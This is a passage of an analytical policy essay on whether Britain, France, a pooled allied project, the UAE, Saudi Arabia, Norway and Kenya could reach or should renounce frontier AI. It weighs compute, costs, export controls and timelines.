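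A second choice is to secure access through the alliance with the United States. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a plan of this kind for middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought advises them against developing frontier AI, because catching up looks too hard. Instead, since the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, they should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To give the United States more to lose by cutting them off, they should host data centres, adopt AI widely and buy shares in the leading developers. If Washington still refused, they should be willing to turn to China.

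There is an economic argument that access to AI could be enough. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled workers, trusted brands and other things that are mostly outside the United States. If several developers compete on price, a large part of the gains could go to the countries that use AI rather than those that build it. Britain would then lose little by never owning a frontier model, as long as it could keep buying access to one.

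The plan's weakness became clear in June, when the American government stopped Anthropic from serving British customers. Hosting data centres and adopting AI give Anthropic reasons to keep serving Britain, but Anthropic already wanted to, so only leverage over the American government would have helped. Britain has less of that leverage than some of the plan's other intended users, such as Taiwan, which makes the chips, and South Korea and Japan, which supply other essential parts of the chip industry. Britain also bought its nuclear missiles from the United States, so a threat to side with China would be hard to believe. A reader of the plan suggested that Britain could take over DeepMind or the chip designer Arm, since both are registered in Britain. But DeepMind's researchers could leave, and Google would probably keep most of the chips that train DeepMind's models.

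AISI tests new American models and has expertise their developers want, which still gives Britain something to trade, as its weapon designs did in 1958. The value of access through the alliance depends on timelines. If AGI is three years away, Britain can have access now, and no British programme would deliver a substitute in time. If AGI is decades away, Britain would risk being cut off throughout that time, and the case for building a fallback is much stronger.

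Pressing for a halt is most attractive under short timelines. A halt would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, reduce whatever danger comes with AGI and give Britain time it doesn't otherwise have. Forethought would have middle powers hold back this demand until they see the United States heading for total dominance. It thinks Washington might refuse, since a pause is a large sacrifice for a country that thinks the risk is low. It also warns that middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so a government that saves the demand for last will have the least to bargain with. Making the demand early also has a drawback, because Britain would be asking the same government for access and for restraint.

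### Does Britain act as if it were now or never?

Britain has mostly chosen access. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, Foreign Affairs, February 2026) described Britain as aligning with the United States, and the cut-off did not change that. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI defence partnership with Washington in September. In October OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

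The alliance may also explain why Britain did not sign a joint statement in September, led by Norway and Finland, in which more than 20 countries called for controls on frontier models. Some accounts date the statement to October, but The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) places it before the UN General Assembly. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said Britain should have signed. According to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he thought the government wanted to stay in step with Washington partly because AISI gives it special access to American models.

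Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards for frontier AI. He said this would bring together other initiatives, including Norway's. But the standards he described were meant to secure transparency, safe development and access to models, and he did not call for a halt. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", so even this modest aim will be hard to achieve. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent" from the joint statement but said it could still help coordinate middle powers.

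A government that believed it had one last chance to reach the frontier would spend more, and sooner. In the 1950s Britain went from a cabinet decision to a working hydrogen bomb in 39 months. Britain's planned supercomputer is due in 2030, and under the worked example's short timelines there is at least an even chance that AGI will arrive first. A shortage of money explains only part of the difference. Before the Budget, LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that Healey was expected to give two state investment bodies an extra £20.4 billion, slightly more than the executives had asked for.

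Low spending fits two opposite beliefs, though. A minister who thinks AGI is decades away has no reason to hurry, and one who thinks it is three years away may have concluded that Britain is too late. The rest of the Budget is weak evidence for the second belief. Of more than £700 million for AI, over £415 million went to security, including defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. That is about three times what Sovereign AI received. A government that expects other countries to build powerful AI soon would spend this way, but so would one responding to a summer of alarming incidents, whatever its ministers think about AGI.

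### What Britain would lose by signing

Britain could promise not to develop frontier AI without cancelling any programme. Under a treaty that barred only training at the frontier, it could continue chip design, drug discovery, university research and nearly everything else the government now funds. But it would give up the option to try later. If catching up takes five to seven years, that option is worth between 0 and 11 points under short timelines and more than 60 under long ones, or about 6 if Britain had to pay to stay level until AGI. Like Sweden in 1968, Britain might settle for less than the option is worth, because it shows little sign of wanting to use it.

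How the promise treats DeepMind could matter more than any of these figures. If it covered all frontier work on British soil, Google would have to move its London research abroad, and Britain would lose highly paid jobs and much of its pool of experienced engineers. If it covered only British-owned developers, DeepMind could stay, and British negotiators would presumably insist on this version. The difference between the two versions would disappear if the treaty also stopped the American companies.

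In return, Britain would probably ask first for protection against another cut-off like June's. It could seek a standing exemption from American export controls on models, notice before any cut-off, and a legal right for AISI to test new systems before release. But a commerce secretary could suspend all of these with another letter. A copy of a frontier model in a British-controlled data centre would be safer, since Washington could forbid its use but not switch it off. The copy would go out of date within months unless the treaty required regular replacements, and Britain would need far more computing power of its own to run it for the whole country. American officials would also worry about theft, so they might agree only if Britain used the copy solely for defence and essential public services.

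## France and a pooled project by allied states

Unlike Britain, France has a company of its own that trains large general-purpose models from scratch. Mistral AI, which started in April 2023, launched its biggest model, Large 4, in October 2026. A French promise to renounce frontier AI would therefore restrict an existing business as well as rule out a later attempt to build frontier models.

### How far behind Mistral is

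Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 52 billion of them at a time. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens (Mistral, 2026). OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*.

In October the testing company Artificial Analysis scored a preview of Large 4 at 38 points and Astra at 53. That made Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open models beat it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. One of them was a third of its size and cost less than a quarter as much per task. Large 4 did better on one cybersecurity test, scoring 82 per cent, while Astra, which declined some of the tasks, scored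 zero. A state that wants a model to do security work that American models refuse might value Large 4 more than its overall score suggests.

Later that month Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with one that relies mostly on private tests or withheld answers. Astra's score rose to 57, while the Large 4 preview's fell to 25. The finished Large 4 scores 26 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). The old and new indexes use different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the change fits the finding that public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

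Comparing Large 4 with Chinese models gives a rough estimate of how far it trailed American ones. On the older index, Large 4 scored slightly above an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and below Kimi K3. If the published lags for those two models are right, Large 4 was about as good at launch as American models had been seven to fourteen months earlier. Its weak results on private tests suggest the lag was closer to fourteen months.

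Mistral was no closer to the frontier in 2025. Its Medium 3 model, released that May, scored 133 on the general index reported in Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*, when the best American model had 147. That 14-point gap is about a year of progress at the frontier.

Mistral has stayed roughly that close on relatively little money. It has raised at least $3.9 billion, including €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. The full amount would have covered about four months of xAI's reported spending in 2025.

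Mistral trained Large 4 on only 3,800 chips and is now building much more capacity. The table compares its plans with the worked example's two timelines, which put the median arrival of AGI at the end of 2029 and the end of 2050.

| Mistral's computing power | Date | Chance AGI has arrived by then, short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 megawatts and 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | Due in the second quarter of 2026 | – | – |
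| 200 megawatts across Europe | End of 2027 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 gigawatt in total | 2030 (taken as the end of the year) | 60% | 11% |

Mistral plans to install 13,800 GPUs at its French site (CRN, *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*), and Mensah (2026) gives the planned opening date. An earlier plan was for 18,000 chips in the same part of France (The Decoder, *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*). European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* gives the 2027 target, which includes a site in Sweden, and IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the 2030 target. Gulf investors are backing larger campuses in France, but Mistral would not automatically get the chips there.

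Mistral's 2027 target of 200 megawatts is two thirds of the power of Colossus 1, which xAI has already stopped using for frontier training. Going from there to a gigawatt in three years would be a fivefold increase. If world computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow 36-fold in that time, so Mistral's chips would have to do about seven times as much work per watt for the company to keep its share of the total.

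These plans matter for a treaty because a fixed limit on training compute could stop Mistral well before it got near the frontier. If each of the 3,800 chips did 1,000 trillion useful operations a second for three months, training Large 4 took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier developer. At the same rate, the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel could just pass that threshold in three months, and 200 megawatts of them could reach five times the threshold. A limit fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore restrict Mistral by 2027. If the limit rose with the frontier, Mistral could carry on much as it does now.

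France would probably need at least five years to catch up alone. It has a team that already trains large models, but not nearly enough computing power. If catching up took five years, France's option would be worth 11 points under short timelines and 67 under long ones, the same as Britain's would be with that catch-up time. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any single middle power could pay for a frontier programme without putting its economy on something like a war footing.

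In November 2025 France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative, which is meant to attract public and private money and the backing of 30 leading researchers, according to *Capability club* by the European Council on Foreign Relations. The think tank wants other middle powers to set up similar programmes and link them.

### What pooling changes

Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so five countries can split the cost of training one model instead of each paying to train its own. The cost of running the model rises with use, and each country can pay for its own use. The countries can also share the cost of the kind of expert-labelled data that leading developers pay for privately.

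Pooling also gives a project enough researchers in one place. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta's quick recovery after it hired from its rivals suggests they were right.

Computing power is harder to pool because there is little of it. Abecassis and colleagues cite an October 2025 count of chips in large clusters, in which the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100s, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. These would help a great deal, but it would have to buy most of the chips from American companies.

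Even a pooled project would need time to build a data centre. Leicht's benchmark for a large one is 18 to 24 months, according to 80,000 Hours. The members would also have to agree on who pays and where to build, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that slow decisions by consensus have held back some international projects. They suggest having a few core sites, with managers who can act without asking every member.

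If a joint project took one year to negotiate and four to build, France would catch up in five years, no sooner than the optimistic estimate for France alone. Pooling would help France mainly by making the attempt affordable. It would also cut the catch-up time to five years for Australia or Norway, which would need far longer alone and might never succeed.

### Leicht's moonshot

Leicht's *The Moonshot* sets out the most ambitious plan for a joint project, though he doubts that it will happen. He wrote it in June 2026, just after Washington's order led Anthropic to shut down Fable. He had previously argued in *The Race Worth Winning*, a Carnegie Endowment paper he wrote with Dean Ball, that middle powers should compete at adopting AI.

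Leicht's argument rests on the premises that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that allies cannot rely on the United States to share it. If both are true, he argues, a country that wants to be sovereign needs its own frontier system, whatever it costs. He has disputed both premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing. He expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea could never work.

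Among the possible members, Europe has the largest economy and tax base, Canada and Britain have researchers, and Japan and South Korea have important positions in the chip industry. Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He would therefore start with the European Union, Canada and Australia and keep membership open to the others.

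In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. He calls the $500 billion figure an educated guess. That sum is about 15 per cent of France's annual output, but only about 2 per cent of the combined output of the European Union, Canada and Australia.

The project would need roughly 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At the power Mistral needs per chip, they would draw nearly 10 gigawatts, more than thirty times as much as Colossus 1. Mistral borrowed $830 million for its French site, or about $60,000 per chip. If that loan covers the site's full cost, 3 million chips at the same rate would cost $180 billion, which leaves $320 billion for electricity, staff and replacement hardware. Leicht's $500 billion total is therefore at least plausible.

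Leicht's $125 billion a year is also far more than Abecassis and colleagues had in mind. They projected that the world's leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster about $21 billion, though they warned that the method was unreliable and cited forecasts of clusters costing hundreds of billions. American spending has since risen sharply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and says that no coalition could come close. Leicht's figure is less than a fifth of that. The comparison is imperfect because the companies also build data centres to serve customers, but it suggests that his figure is closer than theirs to what the frontier now costs.

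The United States could stop the project by blocking exports of Nvidia chips or access to American coding agents, which now do much of the programming at frontier laboratories. It could also impose tariffs on unrelated goods or share less intelligence. Leicht proposes that the project's members respond by threatening to withhold the Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips that American AI needs. But he does not expect South Korea to join, so the starting group could threaten to withhold only the Dutch machines.

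Washington could also tempt members to leave. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether Britain would refuse. He wants members to commit most of their money, people and infrastructure in advance.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, would use the same coalition for something cheaper. Its members would pool their positions in the supply chain and bargain for access to American models, and would build their own only if that failed. This plan can fail in the same way, because Washington could still pick off members one by one, but failure would cost much less than $500 billion. guywj admits that the Netherlands has so far got almost no leverage from ASML and has faced more American pressure because of it. The plan also has a hidden cost. If Leicht is right about the price of delay, a year spent bargaining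 for access adds $200 billion to the bill for building a model later.

Leicht says the project probably won't happen. A finance ministry would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no obvious customers, and he thinks no treasury would happily pay its share. He compares the model to a warplane, which a government buys because it wants one, not to earn the money back.

### Copy the leaders or try something new

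The proposals also disagree about what a joint laboratory should build.

| Proposal | Members | Technical bet |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht | The European Union, Canada and Australia first | The leaders' own method, with hired engineers and enormous computing power |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies with strengths in AI | Shared basic training, then new methods for reasoning and reliability, with many small experiments and a few large training runs |
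| ECFR | The European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea | Different kinds of AI, such as systems that control robots |

Leicht scorns basic research that would produce its first results only after American superintelligence is in use. ECFR answers that today's methods may soon run into limits, and that a breakthrough could make frontier AI much cheaper. But it accepts that a new method would still need a lot of computing power. To provide that power, the European Union would let the project's other members use its gigafactories in return for money and access to their own computers.

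Abecassis and colleagues take a middle position, citing DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that got close to the leaders while spending less. These companies are good evidence that fast following can work, but neither has caught up with the leaders, so they offer little evidence on whether a joint project could.

The choice between the proven method and new ideas depends on when AGI arrives. Nobody can say how long a breakthrough will take, so a government that needs a result by 2031 should prefer the proven method, if it can afford it. With decades available, it can try several new ideas and wait for one to succeed. Even then, a cheap new method would not put the allied states ahead for long if the leaders could copy it.

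### When a joint project makes sense

Leicht's estimate implies that a project starting at the end of 2026 would cost $600 billion, because six months have passed since he made it. If this equals the 20 points that a programme costs in the worked example, one point is worth $30 billion, and the prize of 100 points is worth $3 trillion to all the members together. Staying level with the leaders costs 2 points, or $60 billion, a year until AGI arrives.

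With a constant yearly chance of AGI and a median of m years, the average wait is about 1.44m years. A project that needs five years is therefore worth

2<sup>−5/m</sup> × (100 − 2.88m) − 20

where the first factor is the chance of finishing in time and 2.88m is the cost of staying level during the wait. The formula gives a low value at both ends. If AGI is close, the project probably finishes too late. If AGI is far away, the members have to pay to keep up for decades.

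Fast following is the main alternative. Suppose a group that stays about a year behind the frontier, as Mistral does, gains 20 points after costs, no matter when AGI arrives. The last column assumes that the joint project starts a year late, so it finishes in six years and costs another $200 billion.

| Median arrival of AGI | Chance of finishing in time | Joint project, started now | Fast following | Joint project, started a year late |
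|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2029 | 31% | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| 2032 | 56% | 26 | 20 | 15 |
| 2036 | 71% | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2044 | 82% | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 2050 | 87% | 7 | 20 | 0 |

The joint project beats fast following if the median arrival date is between about 2031 and 2044. The Metaculus forecast of late 2032 or early 2033 falls within that range, while the AI Futures Project's forecast falls before it and the expert panel's falls after it. A government undecided between the latter two should not average them to about 2038 and conclude that it ought to join, because the project does worse than fast following under either forecast.

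The range depends heavily on the value of following. If following is worth 10 points instead of 20, the range widens to 2030–2049. If it is worth more than about 30, the joint project never makes sense. The range would have no upper limit if sales of the model paid for keeping up, but Leicht sees no business case for being second best.

Following is probably worth more when progress is slow. Leicht points out that if a new product takes two years to reach the market, it matters little that a rival discovered it a few months earlier. But if AI also speeds up testing and manufacturing, a lead of a few months can grow with every product cycle. The assumed constant value of 20 points for following is therefore too high under short timelines and too low under long ones, and the true range probably begins and ends somewhat earlier.

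"Now or never" fits the joint project better than it fitted a programme by Nearland. After a year's delay, the project barely matches fast following even on the most favourable date. With a median of 2036, it loses 10 points, about two thirds of them because of the higher cost rather than the risk that AGI arrives first. This differs from the earlier result that delay matters little under long timelines, which assumed that the price of a programme stayed the same. Leicht's figure for the rising price is a guess, though, and if it is much too high, there is less reason to hurry.

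### What a group gives up by signing

A group of states can have a lot to give up even if none of its members does. Suppose five countries would each gain a fifth of the prize, or 20 points, from having frontier AI. A country that tried alone would have to bear the full cost of a programme, which is also 20 points, so it would gain nothing even if it were certain to succeed. Each country therefore gives up nothing by renouncing frontier AI, and the five individual losses add up to zero.

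The five countries would share one programme and gain the whole prize of 100 points. If the median arrival date is 2032, their joint option is worth 26 points, or about $780 billion. They would ask for that much if the treaty banned both frontier training and fast following. If it banned only frontier training, they could still gain 20 points by following, so they would ask for the remaining 6.

How much the allied states could get for renouncing frontier AI also depends on whether the leaders believe the group will form. If the leaders give it a one-in-ten chance, they may discount 26 points to less than 3. Leicht's doubts about his own project would therefore weaken the bargaining position of the states he wants to help.

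The leaders could give up even less by making separate offers. Suppose the project needs all five members and each expects an equal share of the 26 points, a little over 5. The leaders could offer one country 6 points to sign alone. The project would fail without that country, so the other four would again need no compensation to sign. The leaders would get all five signatures for about 6 points instead of 26. The promise would have to cover joint projects as well as national ones, or the country could accept the offer and still join the project.

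If the project could survive the loss of any one member, the leaders would have to make offers to several members to break it up. The commitment that Leicht recommends would also mean the leaders had to offer each country more, because a country that had already handed over most of its money and chips would lose more by leaving.

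## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Leicht doubts that any European finance ministry would pay for a joint frontier project. Money is less of a problem for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Gulf sovereign funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to a June 2026 Atlantic Council article. Both countries also have cheap energy and can build power stations quickly. But neither makes its own AI chips, and the US government decides who in either country may buy American ones.

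### What the two states are building

State-backed bodies in the Emirates plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). They are building a solar and battery plant that should supply a steady gigawatt from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. In the United States, by contrast, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection.

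Researchers are harder to find. The Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* gave the Emirates 17.5 points out of 25 for AI readiness, which put the country in the second-highest band, but noted that the country still relies on foreign talent. Both states have founded research universities, but these will probably take a generation to change this.

The main Emirati AI company is G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its Saudi counterpart is Humain. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns 51 per cent of Humain, and the state oil company Aramco has owned the rest since 1 November.

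| | Stargate UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | First 200 megawatts close to completion | First 14 megawatts of a new Nvidia order due |
| Next stage | 1 gigawatt by about late 2029 | Another 70 megawatts of Nvidia systems from mid-2027, and 100 megawatts at Neom in phases from late 2027 |
| Long-term plan | Part of a 5-gigawatt campus | 3 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 by 2034 |

These are mostly plans. Data centres in the Emirates used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of roughly 340 megawatts. In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described Stargate's first 200 megawatts as almost finished, though The National described its progress as unclear. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026), the rating agency S&P expects the two states together to add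 only 2 to 3 gigawatts by 2030, which is less than 2 per cent of the world total and well short of the nearly 10 gigawatts that Leicht's joint project would need.

A recent Saudi loan shows how much easier it is to arrange power than chips. In November a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The loan will pay for about 25 megawatts of chips and for grid work that could eventually supply up to a gigawatt.

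### Hosting a model and training one

A country that hosts a foreign company's AI supplies land, electricity and buildings, and earns rent. The company keeps the model and the knowledge of how to train it. A gigawatt of chips in Abu Dhabi therefore does not mean that the Emirates could train a frontier model on them.

Humain has already promised much of its capacity to foreign tenants. It has ordered up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips, but 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American client, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). That leaves roughly 12,000 chips, slightly fewer than Mistral plans for its site near Paris. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has provisionally taken half of the first 100 megawatts at Neom. Humain wants to sign up customers before it builds and use their contracts to raise money, so it could not easily take the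 chips back for its own training run.

Both states train models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute built Falcon Arabic on text originally written in Arabic, which makes up only about 0.6 per cent of the training data of leading models. In September 2025 G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on an Alibaba model. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon reported that its published mathematics results were based partly on problems that were probably in its training data.

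Gulf models score well behind the frontier in independent tests. In October 2026, Mistral's Large 4 scored highest among the models Artificial Analysis had tested from outside the United States and China, so any Emirati or Saudi model it had tested was at least as far behind the leaders as Large 4.

The Emirates' state companies also buy American AI. The oil company ADNOC has a system based on a 70-billion-parameter language model. But in November it agreed with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

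### Chips by permission

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At the rate assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, 35,000 chips could perform nearly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, almost three times the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier developer. That is still far from today's frontier, since even Colossus 1 has more than six times as many chips.

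Washington went further for the Emirates in July 2026. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive unlimited numbers of advanced AI chips in the Emirates without a licence. Other buyers, including Emirati state-owned corporations, still need licences, so a new state company set up to train a frontier model would have to apply for one.

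Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group of countries that the Emirates joined, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, and Humain still needs licences for its chips. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template if Washington offers similar terms to other Gulf states (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026).

G42 and Core42 have this privilege only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" or obtain a new approval. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company means. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. The condition might require only registration in an American state, or it might require the sale of a majority stake. Bloomberg reported in September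 that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

### How supplier control lowers the price

Suppose that the Emirates could reach the frontier in five years with a steady supply of American chips. If q is the chance that Washington keeps supplying them for that long, the option to try is worth

the larger of zero and q × P(A > L) × V − K

This assumes that the state has already spent its money when the supply stops. With the same prize of 100 and cost of 20 as before, the results are:

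| Chance that supply continues | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 67 |
| 75% | 4 | 45 |
| 50% | 0 | 23 |
| 25% | 0 | 2 |

G42's current approval lasts 270 days, so a five-year programme would need about six renewals of that length. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being granted, G42 would have a 53 per cent chance of getting all six. The option would then be worth nothing under short timelines and about 26 points under long ones.

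The loss is smaller if Washington refuses at the start, before the state has spent anything. A 50 per cent chance of refusal then only halves the option's value, to about 6 points under short timelines and 33 under long ones. If Washington refuses later, the state's existing chips keep working, but it falls behind as the leaders install more.

Saudi Arabia probably gives up less than the Emirates. S&P expects most of the kingdom's new capacity only later in the decade. Even with a sure supply of chips, if Saudi Arabia needed seven years to catch up, its option would be worth nothing under short timelines and 62 points under long ones.

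The United States could therefore keep both states from the frontier without a treaty by refusing to sell them chips. But a refusal would put at risk the $1.4 trillion the Emirates has pledged to invest in the United States and American forces' use of bases in the Emirates. Washington might prefer to pay for a promise to renounce frontier AI if the payment were smaller than the damage from a refusal. The Emirates should accept any payment worth more than its option, so the minimum payment falls as q falls.

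### Can money or China get round American control?

In the Atlantic Council's June article, Bilal Baloch, a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital firm, argues that whichever government has authority over a company also controls its models, wherever they run. His example is that month's order against Anthropic. He thinks capital that is independent of both Washington and Beijing is "built to route around" such control, because Gulf funds can invest in AI without either government's permission.

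Baloch concedes that the chips and frontier models still come from the United States and China, which is a nearly fatal problem for a state that wants to train its own frontier model. Gulf funds invested $23 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of the annual cost of Leicht's project, though they could afford more. Extra money would pay for buildings and engineers, and might persuade Washington to be generous, but it could not replace a licence.

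Gulf states get more from their AI investments abroad than from those at home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is helping to fund data centres of up to 3 gigawatts in France, where Mistral will have priority access to computing power, according to AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*. The Emirates has also announced a €40 billion package for Germany that includes about a gigawatt of data centres. Nvidia is a partner in the French project, so Washington has leverage over it too, but cutting it off would also hurt a European ally. An investor can also keep collecting its share of the profits after promising not to train frontier models itself, so it gives up less by making that promise.

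The other way to avoid American control is to buy from China. Baloch says the Gulf states still deal with Chinese hardware suppliers and defends this as a way to avoid depending on either the United States or China. But in 2024 G42 removed its Huawei equipment and gave up a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

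China would struggle to supply enough chips because its own developers are short of them. A Gulf state that switched to Huawei would risk losing its supply of American chips, and with it most of its data-centre tenants. The Chinese option is therefore more useful as a threat than as a source of chips, because it gives Washington a reason to keep selling. In the price formula, the option adds something to bargaining power, B, but very little to the chance of reaching the frontier.

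Chinese models are a more practical alternative than Chinese chips. The Gulf states could become fast followers by downloading an open model such as Kimi K3 and adapting it on hardware they already own, if their American licences allow it.

### Data centres in a war zone

The war that began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran has made building in the Gulf riskier. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and their services were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it next to an air base that American aircraft use (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

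Reuters reported in September that the Emirates was redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites, with air defences and some facilities underground. Reuters cited anonymous sources and could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or what it would cost. G42 said construction was going ahead as planned. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

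Splitting up the campus would harm training more than hosting, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together, while a company can answer users' questions from many sites. Suppose the redesign added a year to the Emirates' catch-up time and a quarter to the cost of their programme. Even with a guaranteed supply of chips, the value of their option would fall from 11 points to zero under short timelines and from 67 to 59 under long ones.

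### Has the Emirates already been paid for restraint?

Chatham House says the Emirates has "traded aspirations of full technological independence" for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure, and sees this as a deal made from a position of strength. If that is right, a treaty might only have to formalize an existing bargain.

So far as is known, however, the Emirates has mainly given up its freedom to choose partners. G42 cut its ties with Chinese companies, and Microsoft now has a $1.5 billion stake in G42 and a seat on its board. The July rule does not stop G42 from training a frontier model. A government would accept such terms whether it never meant to build one or saw American chips as the quickest way to build one later. Only a large Emirati training run, or a decision to turn one down, would show which is true of the Emirates.

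The bargain has also become less secure. The two governments agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025, and fourteen months later Washington set an expiry date for G42's access. Chatham House warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. A dependable supply of chips for hosting might so be worth more to the Emirates than a cash payment, and a promise not to train frontier models might help them get it.

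Selling G42 could weaken the Emirates' position in those talks. If American investors took control, Washington would have more say over what the company trained, much as it has authority over DeepMind's American owner. An Emirati promise to renounce frontier AI would then give Washington less additional control. A government that hoped to get something in return for that promise would do better to negotiate before the sale.

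Unlike Britain, the Emirates signed the autumn's joint statement calling for controls on frontier models. It probably gives up little by supporting them if the controls apply only to developers. But the leading states have a reason to want a limit on the growth of computing power during a freeze, and that limit could leave much of the Emirates' 5 gigawatts and Humain's 3 gigawatts unbuilt. Both states would then want compensation for lost rent, even if they had no chance of training a frontier model in time.

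## States far from the frontier

The Gulf states could buy most of what they lack if Washington let them. Most other countries would still be far from the frontier even with the same permission. Norway and Kenya are two very different examples. Norway is rich but has only 5.6 million people, while Kenya has about ten times as many people and roughly a quarter of Norway's economic output.

### Could Norway or Kenya finish in time?

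| | Norway | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A national supercomputer with 304 AI chips, and a private plan from 2025 for 100,000 chips near Narvik | A plan by Microsoft and G42, announced in 2024, for a geothermal-powered data centre of 100 megawatts at first |
| Researchers | Universities and six national AI research centres | Universities, and laboratories that IBM and Microsoft opened in Nairobi |
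| Electricity generated | About 150 terawatt-hours a year, mostly hydropower | About 14 terawatt-hours a year |
| Public money | At least 1 billion kroner (about $100 million) for AI research over five years | A national AI strategy since March 2025, and a budget for the whole state of about $33 billion in 2025–26 |

Norway has enough electricity for a frontier programme. Its power stations produce about 17 gigawatts on average, and Leicht's joint project would need nearly 10. Kenya's power stations produce 1.6 gigawatts. If the geothermal data centre grew to a gigawatt, as Microsoft and G42 hoped, it would use more than 60 per cent of what the country generates now.

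Neither government controls many chips. If each chip in Norway's supercomputer did 400 trillion useful operations a second, training on all of them for three months would take about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier developer. The site planned at Narvik would have fewer than half as many chips as Colossus 1, and private companies would decide who used its chips.

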